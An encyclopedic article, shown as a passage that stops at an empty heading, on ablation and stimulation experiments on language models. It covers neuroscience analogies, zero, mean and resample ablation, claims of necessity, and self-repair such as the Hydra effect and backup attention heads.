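# Lesion, stimulation and concept-injection experiments on language models

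## Language model internals and the neuroscience methods borrowed to study them

Lesion, stimulation and concept-injection experiments change something inside a language model while it runs and measure the effect on its output. In a lesion experiment, researchers disable part of the model, much as a stroke disables part of the brain. In a stimulation experiment, they add activity to it, as a surgeon's electrode does. In a concept-injection experiment, they add a known concept and ask the model whether it notices anything. This work is part of interpretability, which tries to explain how neural networks produce their behaviour, and it borrows heavily from neuroscience. According to *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024), the two fields share goals, concepts and methods, and differ mainly in that brains are opaque while artificial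 networks are comparatively easy to inspect.

### From text to next-token scores

Most current language models are transformers, a neural-network design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, units of text that are often words or parts of words. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2024) explain in *Dissociating Language and Thought in Large Language Models* that in pretraining, the model predicts a token from the tokens before it, and the training procedure compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, to reduce the error. The weights stay fixed after training. Activations are the numbers that the model computes with those weights at each layer and token position as it processes a text, so they vary with the text.

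Given the text "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", the model first looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. In Llama 3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, each vector has 2,048 entries. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Each of Llama 3.2-1B's 16 layers adds to it twice.

The first addition comes from the attention heads, 32 per layer in this model, which move information between positions. A head working at the word "of" scores its own position and every earlier one for relevance, averages the information at those positions, weighted by the scores, and adds the result to the stream at "of". This is how a fact about the Eiffel Tower can reach the end of the sentence. The second addition comes from the feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), which handles each position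 separately. It multiplies the vector by a weight matrix, passes the result through a nonlinear function, multiplies by another weight matrix and adds the outcome to the stream. If *x* is the stream entering a layer, *a* the summed output of the heads and *m* the output of the MLP, the stream leaves the layer as *x* + *a* + *m*.

After the last layer, the model compares the final vector at "of" with a stored vector for every token in its vocabulary. Each comparison yields a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

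Anyone who has the model's weights can interrupt this computation at any step and read, replace or add to an activation. Reading copies the activation without changing the run. Lesion experiments replace it with zeros, an average, or the matching activation from another run. Stimulation experiments add a vector to it. In both cases, the later layers continue from the altered value.

### Why intervening tells more than correlating

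Reading a model's activations without changing them reveals only correlations. The usual tool is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on the activations to predict some property of the text, such as whether the subject of a sentence is plural. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) treats linear probes as essentially equivalent to multi-voxel pattern analysis, a method neuroscientists use to decode information from patterns in brain scans. An accurate probe shows that the information is present, but not whether any later layer uses it. This distinction matters in a transformer because the stream at "Tower" begins as a code for that token and the layers mostly add to it. A probe may well recover the word's first letter several layers later, even if the model doesn't use that letter to produce the answer "Paris".

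The Transmitter's *Trading places* illustrates the same gap with L-DOPA, a drug that relieves the symptoms of Parkinson's disease by raising dopamine levels and can also cause headaches. An algorithm could predict the relief from the headaches, but removing the headaches with a painkiller would not change the relief. To find out whether a piece of information inside a model affects its output, researchers have to change that information and run the model again.

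The causal effect of an intervention is the outcome in the altered run minus the outcome in an otherwise identical run without the intervention. The invented numbers below show the logits for two candidate answers to the Eiffel Tower prompt, first with the model intact and then with the output of one attention head set to zero.

| Run | Logit for "Paris" | Logit for "Rome" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
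| Untouched | 14.0 | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| One head set to zero | 11.5 | 9.2 | 2.3 |

The effect on the difference is 2.3 − 5.0 = −2.7. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so the odds of "Paris" over "Rome" fall from about 148 to 1 to about 10 to 1. "Paris" is still the model's answer, so an experimenter who recorded only the answer would conclude that the head did nothing. Another reason researchers often use the difference between two logits is that adding the same amount to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged.

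A model can process the same text twice, once with the head intact and once with its output replaced. A neurologist cannot make this comparison on one patient, who either had the stroke or did not, so medical researchers compare groups of people and hope that they are alike in other respects. The result from the model holds only for that text and replacement value, so a general claim about the head requires tests on many prompts.

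### Three older research traditions

Researchers use lesion studies to infer what a part does from what goes wrong without it. In April 1861 the French surgeon Broca examined a dying man named Leborgne, who had lost his speech twenty-one years earlier and answered every question with the syllable "tan". Leborgne understood almost everything. He could read the time from a watch, and when Broca asked how many years he had spent in the hospital, he opened his hand four times and then held up one finger. He died within the week, and the autopsy revealed a cavity the size of a hen's egg, mostly in the left frontal lobe. Broca argued that a faculty that can be lost while others survive must be separate from them, and he looked for its location where the damage had begun. He was careful about the location because the disease had been spreading for two decades and he had to work out which damage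 came first. He rated the frontal lobe "extremely probable" and a single fold of it only possible. He left the deep parts of the brain undissected to preserve the specimen.

Gajardo-Vidal, Lorca-Puls and colleagues (2021), in *Damage to Broca's area does not contribute to long-term speech production outcome*, studied 134 survivors of strokes in the left frontal lobe. Damage to the white matter, the nerve fibres under the surface, predicted speech problems that lasted beyond three months, and damage to Broca's area itself added nothing to the prediction. They acknowledge that the area may still take part in normal speech. But a stroke usually destroys neighbouring regions together, and for a century and a half researchers had attributed these lasting problems to Broca's area, where the damage was visible on the surface.

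Carl Wernicke supplied the contrasting case in 1874. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* (Roelofs, 2024) reviews his ten patients, four of whom were autopsied. The best known, Susanne Rother, spoke fluently but used wrong words and had trouble understanding speech, and she had damage in her left temporal lobe. Wernicke took the existence of both disorders, one of speaking and one of understanding, as proof of two separate language centres. This was an early form of the argument that neuropsychologists now call double dissociation. His evidence was weak because Rother also had dementia and general brain atrophy, and he admitted that his notes on her lacked detail.

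Lesion experiments on artificial networks began in earnest in 1991, when Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice damaged a small network that they had trained to turn strings of letters into word meanings. The damaged network made errors like those of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may see "peach" and say "apricot". Damage to virtually any part of the network produced this pattern, which is a reason for caution when inferring the location of damage from a symptom. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) counts the 1991 study among the classic work it builds on.

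Electrical stimulation is the reverse of lesioning, in that the experimenter adds activity at one place and observes what appears. Gustav Fritsch and Eduard Hitzig did this to dogs in 1870, and *Understanding the brain by controlling neural activity* quotes their conclusion that mental functions depend on circumscribed centres in the cortex. The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield had the advantage that his patients, who were under local anaesthesia, could tell him what they felt. *A little man of some importance* (Catani, 2017) re-examines the data that Penfield and Edwin Boldrey published in 1937 from 126 of these patients. Stimulating the motor strip moved patients' limbs, and W. W. Norton's *Stimulation of the Conscious Human Brain* notes that the movements surprised them because they had not willed them. *Harvey Cushing and Sigmund Freud shaking hands* reports that in a small number of patients,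 current applied to the temporal lobe brought back vivid scenes from the past, which ended when Penfield switched it off and returned when he switched it on again. Penfield and Perot (1963) also list sudden feelings of fear or loneliness.

These results fall short of direct proof of what a region does. Penfield and Boldrey summed up their maps in the homunculus, a distorted human figure laid out along the cortex, but Catani's reanalysis shows that the sites for different body parts overlap heavily. He adds that stimulation activates the network connected to the electrode as well as the tissue beneath it. In some places, current instead blocks a function, acting as a temporary lesion. *Timing and location of speech errors induced by direct cortical stimulation* explains that doctors in present-day surgery look for places where stimulation stops the patient talking, so that they can avoid cutting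 there.

Penfield accepted his patients' reports of what they experienced. Psychologists have had reason to be warier of such reports, especially since Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson published "Telling More Than We Can Know" in 1977. In one of their experiments, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row, and preferred the rightmost to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and nearly all denied its influence when the experimenters suggested it. In another experiment, people who had memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, but explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard a description of such a situation gave much the same explanations as the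 people in it. They concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and rely instead on plausible theories about why anyone would behave that way. Psychologists call a sincere but unfounded account of this sort confabulation. Nisbett and Wilson allowed, however, that people know a good deal about their own sensations, plans and current focus of attention.

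The same doubt applies to language models' reports about themselves, since models learn from enormous amounts of text in which people describe their thoughts and could produce a convincing self-description from that alone. Checking a report requires knowing the state it is supposed to describe. Nisbett and Wilson knew the true cause because they had arranged it, and the concept-injection study by Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic applies the same idea to a model's activations.

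### Where the analogy with the brain holds and where it fails

Language models are much easier to experiment on than brains. Chris Olah's essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021) explains that researchers can record every artificial neuron without noise on as many inputs as they like, see the strength of every connection, and study the same network in different laboratories, whereas neuroscientists study different brains. Researchers can also remove one attention head, leave its neighbours intact, and restore the head on the next run. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues needed 134 patients and a regression analysis to approximate that kind of separation in the brain. Outside researchers need a model's weights for these experiments, and *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) points out that models are hard to probe directly when they are available only through an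 API, which returns outputs but hides the internals.

Researchers have complete access to a language model's internals but still do not fully understand them. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) observes that an experimenter with perfect data may still fail to find a satisfying mechanism, and can no longer blame gaps in the explanation on something unmeasured. The Transmitter reports part of the difficulty: in the worst case, the number of interventions needed to understand a network fully grows exponentially with its size. Llama 3.2-1B, for example, has 512 attention heads, which can be switched off in roughly 10¹⁵⁴ different combinations.

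The main folds of the cortex are the same from person to person, so Broca could tell other doctors which fold to examine. In language models, the seventh head in the twelfth layer of one model has no particular counterpart in a model that another company trained. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists artificial networks' lack of true inheritance and developmental constraints as one difference from brains, and adds that these networks seem to encode information in a more tangled way. Models still share some regularities at a coarser level. Roll and colleagues zeroed weights in five models of about a billion parameters and found that damage to attention and damage to MLPs led to different mixtures of language errors, a contrast that recurred across three model families.

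Lesion studies of patients and models also differ in when they measure the deficit. Gajardo-Vidal and colleagues tested people at least three months after a stroke, so that the brain could reorganise first, and their result describes the deficits that remained. A model with fixed weights does not relearn anything between runs, so researchers measure its immediate deficit. This measurement is cleaner, but less comparable to results from long-term patients.

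Researchers also need to know which functions to look for. Broca complained that uncertain analysis of the functions was the greatest obstacle to finding their organs. Neurologists have since made progress. Mahowald and colleagues cite people with global aphasia, an almost total loss of language, who can still play chess and solve arithmetic problems. This is good evidence that language and reasoning rely on different mechanisms in humans. Nobody has a settled list of functions for language models, and it is uncertain how far the human list applies to them.

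In *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) perturbed a model with 13 billion parameters and fed its errors into a statistical model that predicts where a stroke patient's brain damage lies. They then compared the prediction with the real lesions of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The match was better than chance in 67% of the picture-naming conditions and 68.3% of the sentence-completion conditions. Because the prediction and the choice of patients both depend on the model's errors, a match is better evidence of how human-like those errors were than of how the network is organised, and the team claims no shared mechanism. Roll and colleagues set a stricter test by scoring more than 112,000 outputs of damaged models on the same list of symptoms as 6,000 human responses, 5,000 of them from people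 with aphasia. The models showed every symptom on the list, but in largely different proportions from the patients. They infer that the classic aphasias owe much to how human brains learn and process language, and are not a general result of disrupting language in any system that has it.

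## Ablation and the claim that a component is necessary

Researchers call a lesion to a language model an ablation. If the model does much worse after they ablate a component, they usually call that component necessary.

A component is necessary for a behaviour on a stated set of prompts if replacing the component's output makes the behaviour fail or weaken by a stated amount. An attention head may be necessary for completing "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" but not when a user asks for the same fact in other words.

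A component can be necessary for a behaviour without performing or storing it, though people often infer both from necessity. Suppose an MLP at the word "Tower" retrieves the city and an attention head then moves this information to the word "of". Ablating the head would stop the model from answering "Paris", although the head neither retrieves nor stores the fact. Ablation also doesn't show whether the component would be enough on its own, as Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, or whether researchers have found every part that the task needs.

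### Zero, mean and resample ablation

A transformer has no neutral value that stands for a missing component, so the experimenter has to replace the component's output with some other value. Let *c*(*p*) be the component's output on a prompt *p*, and let *c̄* be its average output over a reference set of prompts. Then *c*(*p*) = *c̄* + *d*(*p*), where *d*(*p*) is the deviation from the average on that prompt. The three common kinds of ablation remove different parts of this sum. Resample ablation uses another prompt, *p′*, drawn at random from the reference set.

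| Ablation | Replacement for *c*(*p*) | What the residual stream loses | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | *c̄* + *d*(*p*) | How well does the model do if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean | *c̄* | *d*(*p*) | How well does it do if the component adds the same thing on every prompt? |
| Resample | *c*(*p′*) | *d*(*p*) − *d*(*p′*) | How well does it do if the component adds what belongs to another prompt? |

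Suppose a head adds 5 to one entry of the residual stream on ordinary prompts and 6 on prompts about capital cities. On a prompt about capitals, zero ablation removes all 6. Mean ablation replaces the head's output with its average over ordinary prompts, so it removes only 1. That 1 is what the head adds for the task, because it adds the other 5 whatever the prompt is about. If accuracy on capitals collapses under zero ablation, the cause may be the loss of that constant 5.

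The result of mean ablation depends on the reference set. If half of the reference prompts are about capitals, the mean is 5.5 and ablation removes only 0.5. If all of them are about capitals, the mean is 6 and ablation removes nothing, so the head looks irrelevant to the task. A paper that reports mean ablation therefore needs to state which prompts went into the mean.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) calls zero ablation "a clear test of necessity", which is fair for a head whose usual output is close to zero. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) more cautiously treats a large effect from zero ablation only as evidence of necessity under complete removal. It uses zero ablation because mean ablation often barely distinguished one group of heads from another in a pilot experiment.

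Replacing a component's value can also do harm beyond removing information. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish deletion, which removes information that later layers need, from spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give them a combination of values that never occurred in training. To reduce it, Li and Janson search for the constant replacement value that does the least damage, a method they call optimal ablation. They tested it on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the correct answer is "John". For the median component, the damage under optimal ablation was 11.1% of that under zero ablation, 33.0% of that under mean ablation and 17.7% of that under resampling. None of the four replacements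 carries any information about the prompt, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage under the other three methods to spoofing.

The choice of ablation method matters less in some experiments. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) removed circuits, small sets of components that researchers have identified as responsible for a task. The accuracy drops under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), zero, mean and resample ablation agreed to within seven percentage points when the experimenters removed the parts they had identified. When they kept those parts and replaced everything else, the model's prediction survived in 33% of cases under zero ablation but in 3% under resample ablation.

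### Enabling conditions

Removing a pocket calculator's battery stops it from adding, but the battery performs no step of the addition. It is an enabling condition, just as necessary for multiplication. An experimenter who knew only that removing the battery stopped addition might mistake it for the adding circuit.

Language models depend on a few very large activations whose values hardly change with the text. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) found that these activations are thousands of times larger than the typical one and occur mostly at the first token of a text or at punctuation marks. When they set four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, but when they set them to their average values instead, accuracy was 68.94%. In the layers after these activations appear, attention concentrates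 on the tokens that carry them, and those tokens contribute a nearly constant amount to the attention output.

In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025), Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues repeated the experiment on a wider range of models. The table gives their results in perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 7 corresponds to guessing among 7 equally likely tokens at each step.

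| Model | Intact | Massive activations set to zero | Set to their mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 9.07 | 6,249 | 9.07 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 | 7.26 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 4.99 | about 26 million | 4.99 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 | 6.38 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 | 6.08 |

In the first three models, zero ablation would make these activations look necessary for almost any task. Mean ablation shows that the models depend on the constant value and that its variation makes no difference. In the last two models, even zero ablation has little effect, and Owen and colleagues found no clear indicator of which models depend on the constant.

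An earlier result may show how easily a component that the whole model depends on can be mistaken for one with a more specific function. *Unveiling A Core Linguistic Region in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that resetting a single weight in LLaMA2-13B, at position 2100 of a normalisation layer, raised perplexity from 5.865 to 83,224, and describes the outcome as a loss of linguistic competence. Sun and colleagues found one of that model's two massive activations at position 2100 of the residual stream. The matching position suggests, but does not prove, that the weight helps to maintain a constant that the whole model needs.

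Mean ablation can mislead in the other direction. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) cites a warning by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda that zero ablation is unprincipled for a head that always adds the same value. The researchers therefore used mean ablation on the first layer of a small model that predicts number sequences. The squared error rose only from 0.0001 to 0.0002, and they concluded that these heads depend little on their inputs and are comparatively less useful. The result supports the point about inputs, but does not show whether the model could do without the constant value they add, since mean ablation leaves it in place.

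### The syntactic agreement units

In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) used ablation to study grammar in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, Llama-3.2-3B, Falcon3-3B, Phi-4-mini, Gemma-3-4B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and Mistral-7B. They mainly used BLiMP, a benchmark with 1,000 pairs of sentences for each of 67 grammatical phenomena. The sentences in a pair are almost identical, but only one is grammatical.

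A unit in this study is one entry of the residual stream at the output of one layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 3,072 entries each, so it has 86,016 units. For each phenomenon, the team recorded the absolute value of every unit at the last token of each sentence. They compared the values for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences using a Welch *t*-test, which measures the difference between two averages relative to the spread of the values. They kept the 1% of units with the highest scores, about 860 in Llama-3.2-3B. When they split the sentence pairs in half and repeated the selection on each half, the two sets overlapped by 63% to 95%, depending on the phenomenon. The overlap was about 1% when they put arbitrary labels on grammatical sentences, so the procedure wasn't simply picking out units with unusually large values.

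The team used 500 sentence pairs to choose units, set those units to zero, and tested the model on the other 500 pairs. They counted an answer as correct if the model gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 points when they set a random 1% of units to zero. They also varied the number of units and repeated the experiment with the units set to a mean instead of zero.

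| Units ablated | Fall with chosen units (points) | Fall with random units (points) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 | 4.37 |
| 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 | 5.93 |
| 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 | 2.45 |
| 1%, set to a mean | 7.88 | 5.82 | 2.06 |

The averages conceal large differences between models. Accuracy fell by 20.91 points in Gemma and 12.72 in Mistral, but by only 0.76 in DeepSeek.

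Repeating the ablation with a mean instead of zero is a weaker check than it sounds. Kryvosheieva and colleagues describe averaging over all units in all layers and writing that one number into every chosen unit. In five of the seven models the number was almost zero, so the repeat was practically the same as setting the units to zero, and the two sets of results correlated at 0.988 or higher. A unit that normally sits at 5 and rises to 6 would again have lost about 6. Using each unit's own average instead would remove only the rise of about 1.

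The study's title refers to an overlap between the units chosen for different types of agreement, such as subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement. The overlap was 15% to 23%, compared with 6% to 8% between agreement and other phenomena. Agreement also stood out in Russian and Chinese. This evidence is mostly correlational, as the team acknowledges, because it concerns which units respond. The ablations tested each phenomenon's own units and did not isolate the shared ones.

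### Testing the inference

The usual argument from an ablation to a claim of necessity has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Performance on the task fell when researchers removed the component.
2. Random removals of equal size did less harm.
3. The model's other abilities survived.
4. Therefore, the component matters for this task.

How far performance falls after an ablation depends on the measure. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) reports that zeroing a few critical weights in OLMo-7B raised perplexity from 9.59 to 42,024, so the model could no longer predict ordinary text, but lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice science test only from 73.3% to 60.5%. A model can sometimes still pick the likeliest of four fixed answers after damage that ruins its free writing. BLiMP offers two fixed sentences, so it may understate damage in the same way. A fall may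 also come from the replacement value. Hanna and colleagues note that a drop under zero ablation isn't enough to distinguish a unit's importance from the effect of an abnormal activation. If performance doesn't fall at all, the component may still matter, because later components can make up for its loss.

**Random removals did less harm.** This control addresses the worry that any damage of that size would lower the score. Li and Subramani turn it into a formula. They match the random set to the chosen one in size and in its mix of heads and MLPs, and define

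necessity = (accuracy after random removal − accuracy after chosen removal) ÷ intact accuracy.

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% after random units are removed and 35% after the chosen units are removed, its necessity score is (80 − 35) ÷ 90 = 0.5. On average, removing the units chosen by Kryvosheieva and colleagues hurts performance more than removing random units, though the difference is much smaller when 5% of units are removed than when 1% are.

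Comparing an ablation with random removal does not rule out enabling conditions. Sun and colleagues also zeroed an equal number of activations of typical size, and performance did not drop. Massive activations therefore pass this test easily, even though they carry almost no information about the text. Most randomly chosen parts have little effect on any task, so a larger drop from removing a particular part shows that it is important without showing what it is important for.

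**Other abilities survived.** Testing this premise helps show whether a component serves one ability or, like a battery, is needed for many. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did not test it, because they scored each set of units only on the phenomenon they had used to choose it. Li and Subramani tested it in five models on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. For each task, they measured how much accuracy fell when they removed that task's circuit, then subtracted the average fall on the same task when they removed the circuits for the other five. With circuits made of attention heads and whole MLPs, the difference was 0.7 percentage points under one standard method of finding circuits and 5.4 under another. On average, then, removing another task's circuit harmed performance on a task about as much as removing its own.

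This is because the circuits share most of their parts. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, of which 14 were MLPs and three were attention heads. One of the heads directed 7.9 times as much attention to the marker at the start of the text as to the rest of the prompt. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were far more specific to their tasks, with a difference of 29.4 points under the first method and 26.8 under the second, but few neurons recurred from one example of a task to the next. The size of the part researchers remove can therefore determine whether it looks specific to the task.

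A component that fails this premise may still help perform the task. Li and Subramani suggest that models may reuse the same operations for many purposes, as a person uses the same arithmetic for shopping and for cooking. A shared component could be part of each calculation or only keep all of them running, and the fall in accuracy after ablation is the same in both cases.

Even when all three premises hold, they show only that the component matters for this task, not what it does. Suppose an attention head responds only to prompts about capitals, and its output switches on a later MLP that retrieves the right city. Ablating the head would lower accuracy on capitals far more than removing a random component would, and it would leave other abilities intact. Mean ablation would give the same result, since the head's output varies with the prompt. The head would be necessary for naming capitals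 even though the MLP retrieves them.

Researchers can test what a head contributes by running the model on a question about France and replacing the head's output with the one it produced on a question about Japan. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Tokyo", the head carries information about the country. If the answer stays "Paris", the head may be only a switch, since it was "on" in both runs. *Beyond Importance* (2026) bases a measure on a similar contrast between swapping a component's output and deleting it. It classifies a component as transporting content when swapping has the larger effect. In a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, the two groups of components it focused on were classified this way whether deletion meant replacing their output with zero or with the mean.

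## Why removing a component can leave behaviour unchanged

If a model performs a task as well after researchers ablate a component as it did before, the rest of the model can do the task without that component. The component may still have contributed to the task before it was removed, because another part of the model may be able to substitute for it.

In passive redundancy, two components always do the same job. Suppose two attention heads both copy information about the Eiffel Tower to a later MLP, which needs only one copy to raise the logit of "Paris". Removing either head alone leaves the output unchanged, but if both are removed, the MLP no longer raises that logit.

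In self-repair, a later component changes its output when researchers remove an earlier one, and the change makes up for some or all of the loss. For example, if head A adds 2 logits in favour of "Paris", and a later head B adds 2 logits only when A is removed, their combined contribution is 2 logits with or without A.

| Run | A adds | B adds | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2 | 0 | 5 |
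| A ablated | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| B ablated | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Both ablated | 0 | 0 | 3 |

Ablating either head alone changes nothing, but ablating both lowers the logit difference by 2. Researchers who tested the heads only one at a time would dismiss both, although A supplies the 2 logits in every intact run. The joint ablation corrects this mistake, but passive redundancy could produce the same four logit differences. To check for passive redundancy, researchers have to measure B's output with and without A. Here it rises from 0 to 2 when A is removed, whereas under passive redundancy it would stay the same.

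### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe these cases in *The Hydra Effect* using two quantities from causal inference. Let *z* be a component's normal output and *z′* its replacement. Let *m* be the outputs of all other components in the intact run, and *m′* their outputs after the replacement. Let *Y* be the resulting score, such as a logit difference.

Total effect = *Y*(*z′*, *m′*) − *Y*(*z*, *m*)

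Direct effect = *Y*(*z′*, *m*) − *Y*(*z*, *m*)

An ordinary ablation measures the total effect of removing a component, because later components recompute their outputs. To measure the direct effect, researchers hold those outputs at their values from the intact model. For head A, the total effect is 5 − 5 = 0 and the direct effect is 3 − 5 = −2.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) defines self-repair as the total effect minus the direct effect. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to a logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. The result can also be negative, when later components work worse without the head's output. Repair and breakage can cancel, so a score of zero doesn't prove that the later components stayed the same.

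Head B's direct and total effects are both zero in the intact model, so neither measure distinguishes it from a head that has nothing to do with the task. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove more generally in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activation, the same gradient and the same effect when ablated alone.

### Backup heads in the indirect-object circuit

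In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out which heads GPT-2 small uses to complete prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". Three of them, the name movers, attend from the end of the prompt to the correct name and copy it to the output. When Wang's team removed these three, other heads, which the team called backup name movers, took over much of the copying. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) note in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that finding these backups required a search through combinations of heads, guided by a prior guess about their function.

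Gong and colleagues measured how much the backup heads compensate in the same circuit. Removing the three name movers reduced the logit difference between the names only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of the eight backups rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing all eleven heads together did 1.9 times the total damage of removing each one separately.

To test whether the rise in the backups' output caused the recovery, the team removed the name movers again and held the backups' outputs at their values from the intact run. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, so the change in these heads caused part of the recovery. The backups were already active in the intact model, where they contributed 0.57 logits.

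### The Hydra effect

Wang's team suspected that the cause was dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network to keep it from relying on any one of them. McGrath and colleagues tested this explanation on a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that had been trained without dropout. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one whole attention layer or one MLP at a time with its output on other prompts, and compared the direct effects of the later layers before and after.

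Ablating a layer removes its direct contribution and may also disrupt later layers that depend on it, so McGrath and colleagues expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 increased the direct effect of attention layer 20. They named this compensation by later layers the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when Hercules cut one off.

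They also found that some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the model's most likely token, lowered it less after the team ablated an attention layer that promoted that token. The team calls this normal lowering erasure. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, weaker erasure and larger contributions from other heads together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The balance shifted with depth, and when the team ablated layer 23 of 32, almost all of the compensation came from weaker erasure.

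The experiment rules out dropout as a necessary cause. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components by accident, which would favour networks that tolerate such losses, but they did not test this.

### Single heads and the normalisation layer

Rushing and Nanda removed individual heads and used ordinary text instead of prompts built for one task. Their main measurements covered a million tokens on Pythia-1B, an open research model, and they repeated the test on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest. The repair was usually partial and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head.

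Part of this repair came from a step that researchers often treat as a technicality. Before a transformer compares its final vector with the vocabulary, a normalisation layer divides the vector by a number *S* that is proportional to its length. Removing a helpful head tends to shorten the vector, so *S* falls to a smaller value *S′* and everything left in the vector counts for more. If no other component reacts, the change in the correct token's logit is

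Δlogit = (*S*/*S′* − 1) × original logit + (*S*/*S′*) × direct effect.

Suppose the original logit is 15, the direct effect of removing the head is −0.5, and *S*/*S′* is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.21. The 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect, even though no other component has compensated for its removal.

For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, the ratio *S*/*S′* was above 1 on 90.66% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 98.75% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Across many layers and models, normalisation made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda present the 30% figure as a rough indication, because self-repair is too noisy to give stable percentages.

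Another part of the repair has been traced to individual MLP neurons that erase some of what an earlier head contributes. If a head adds 1 logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the model loses only 0.3. In Llama-7B, whose MLP layers have 11,008 neurons each, the most responsive neuron in the last layer often made up for a tenth of the removed head's direct effect. Which neurons responded depended on the prompt.

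Rushing and Nanda suggest that self-repair may occur because each layer improves a running guess at the next token, so a later head would do a job whenever no earlier head had done it. They observe that the backup name movers also copy names on ordinary text without any ablation, which supports this explanation. However, some heads that handle basic operations, such as continuing a repeated sequence, don't seem to be repaired at all, which counts against it.

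### Switches and counterweights

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that a component called a "backup" is usually a counterweight, which opposes another component all the time and opposes it less when that other component's signal weakens. The word "backup" suggests instead that it switches on when the other component fails.

In the two-head example, a single ablation can't show whether B is a counterweight, which always adds 2 minus whatever A adds, or a switch, which adds 2 only when A adds nothing. Either way, B adds 0 in the intact run and 2 when A is removed, as in the table above. The difference appears only when researchers turn A down halfway, from 2 to 1. A counterweight then adds 1, while a switch still adds 0.

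Ahmad and colleagues ran this kind of test on four models that judged statements true or false. They identified one or two neurons per model that carried about half of the effect on the verdict. They then moved each neuron's activation in steps from its value on a statement to its value on a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how much 81 later units contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly, and 52 of these units worked as counterweights. In the indirect-object circuit of GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test also changed roughly linearly, and all seven were counterweights.

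This is good evidence against a sudden switch in the units that fit the line, but weaker evidence that self-repair has a single explanation. The main experiment covers one task, and the team selected units whose outputs favour or suppress words related to truth and falsehood. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate. However, the team swapped a signal for its opposite instead of removing it, and a swap does not necessarily shorten the final vector.

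### Self-repair in larger models

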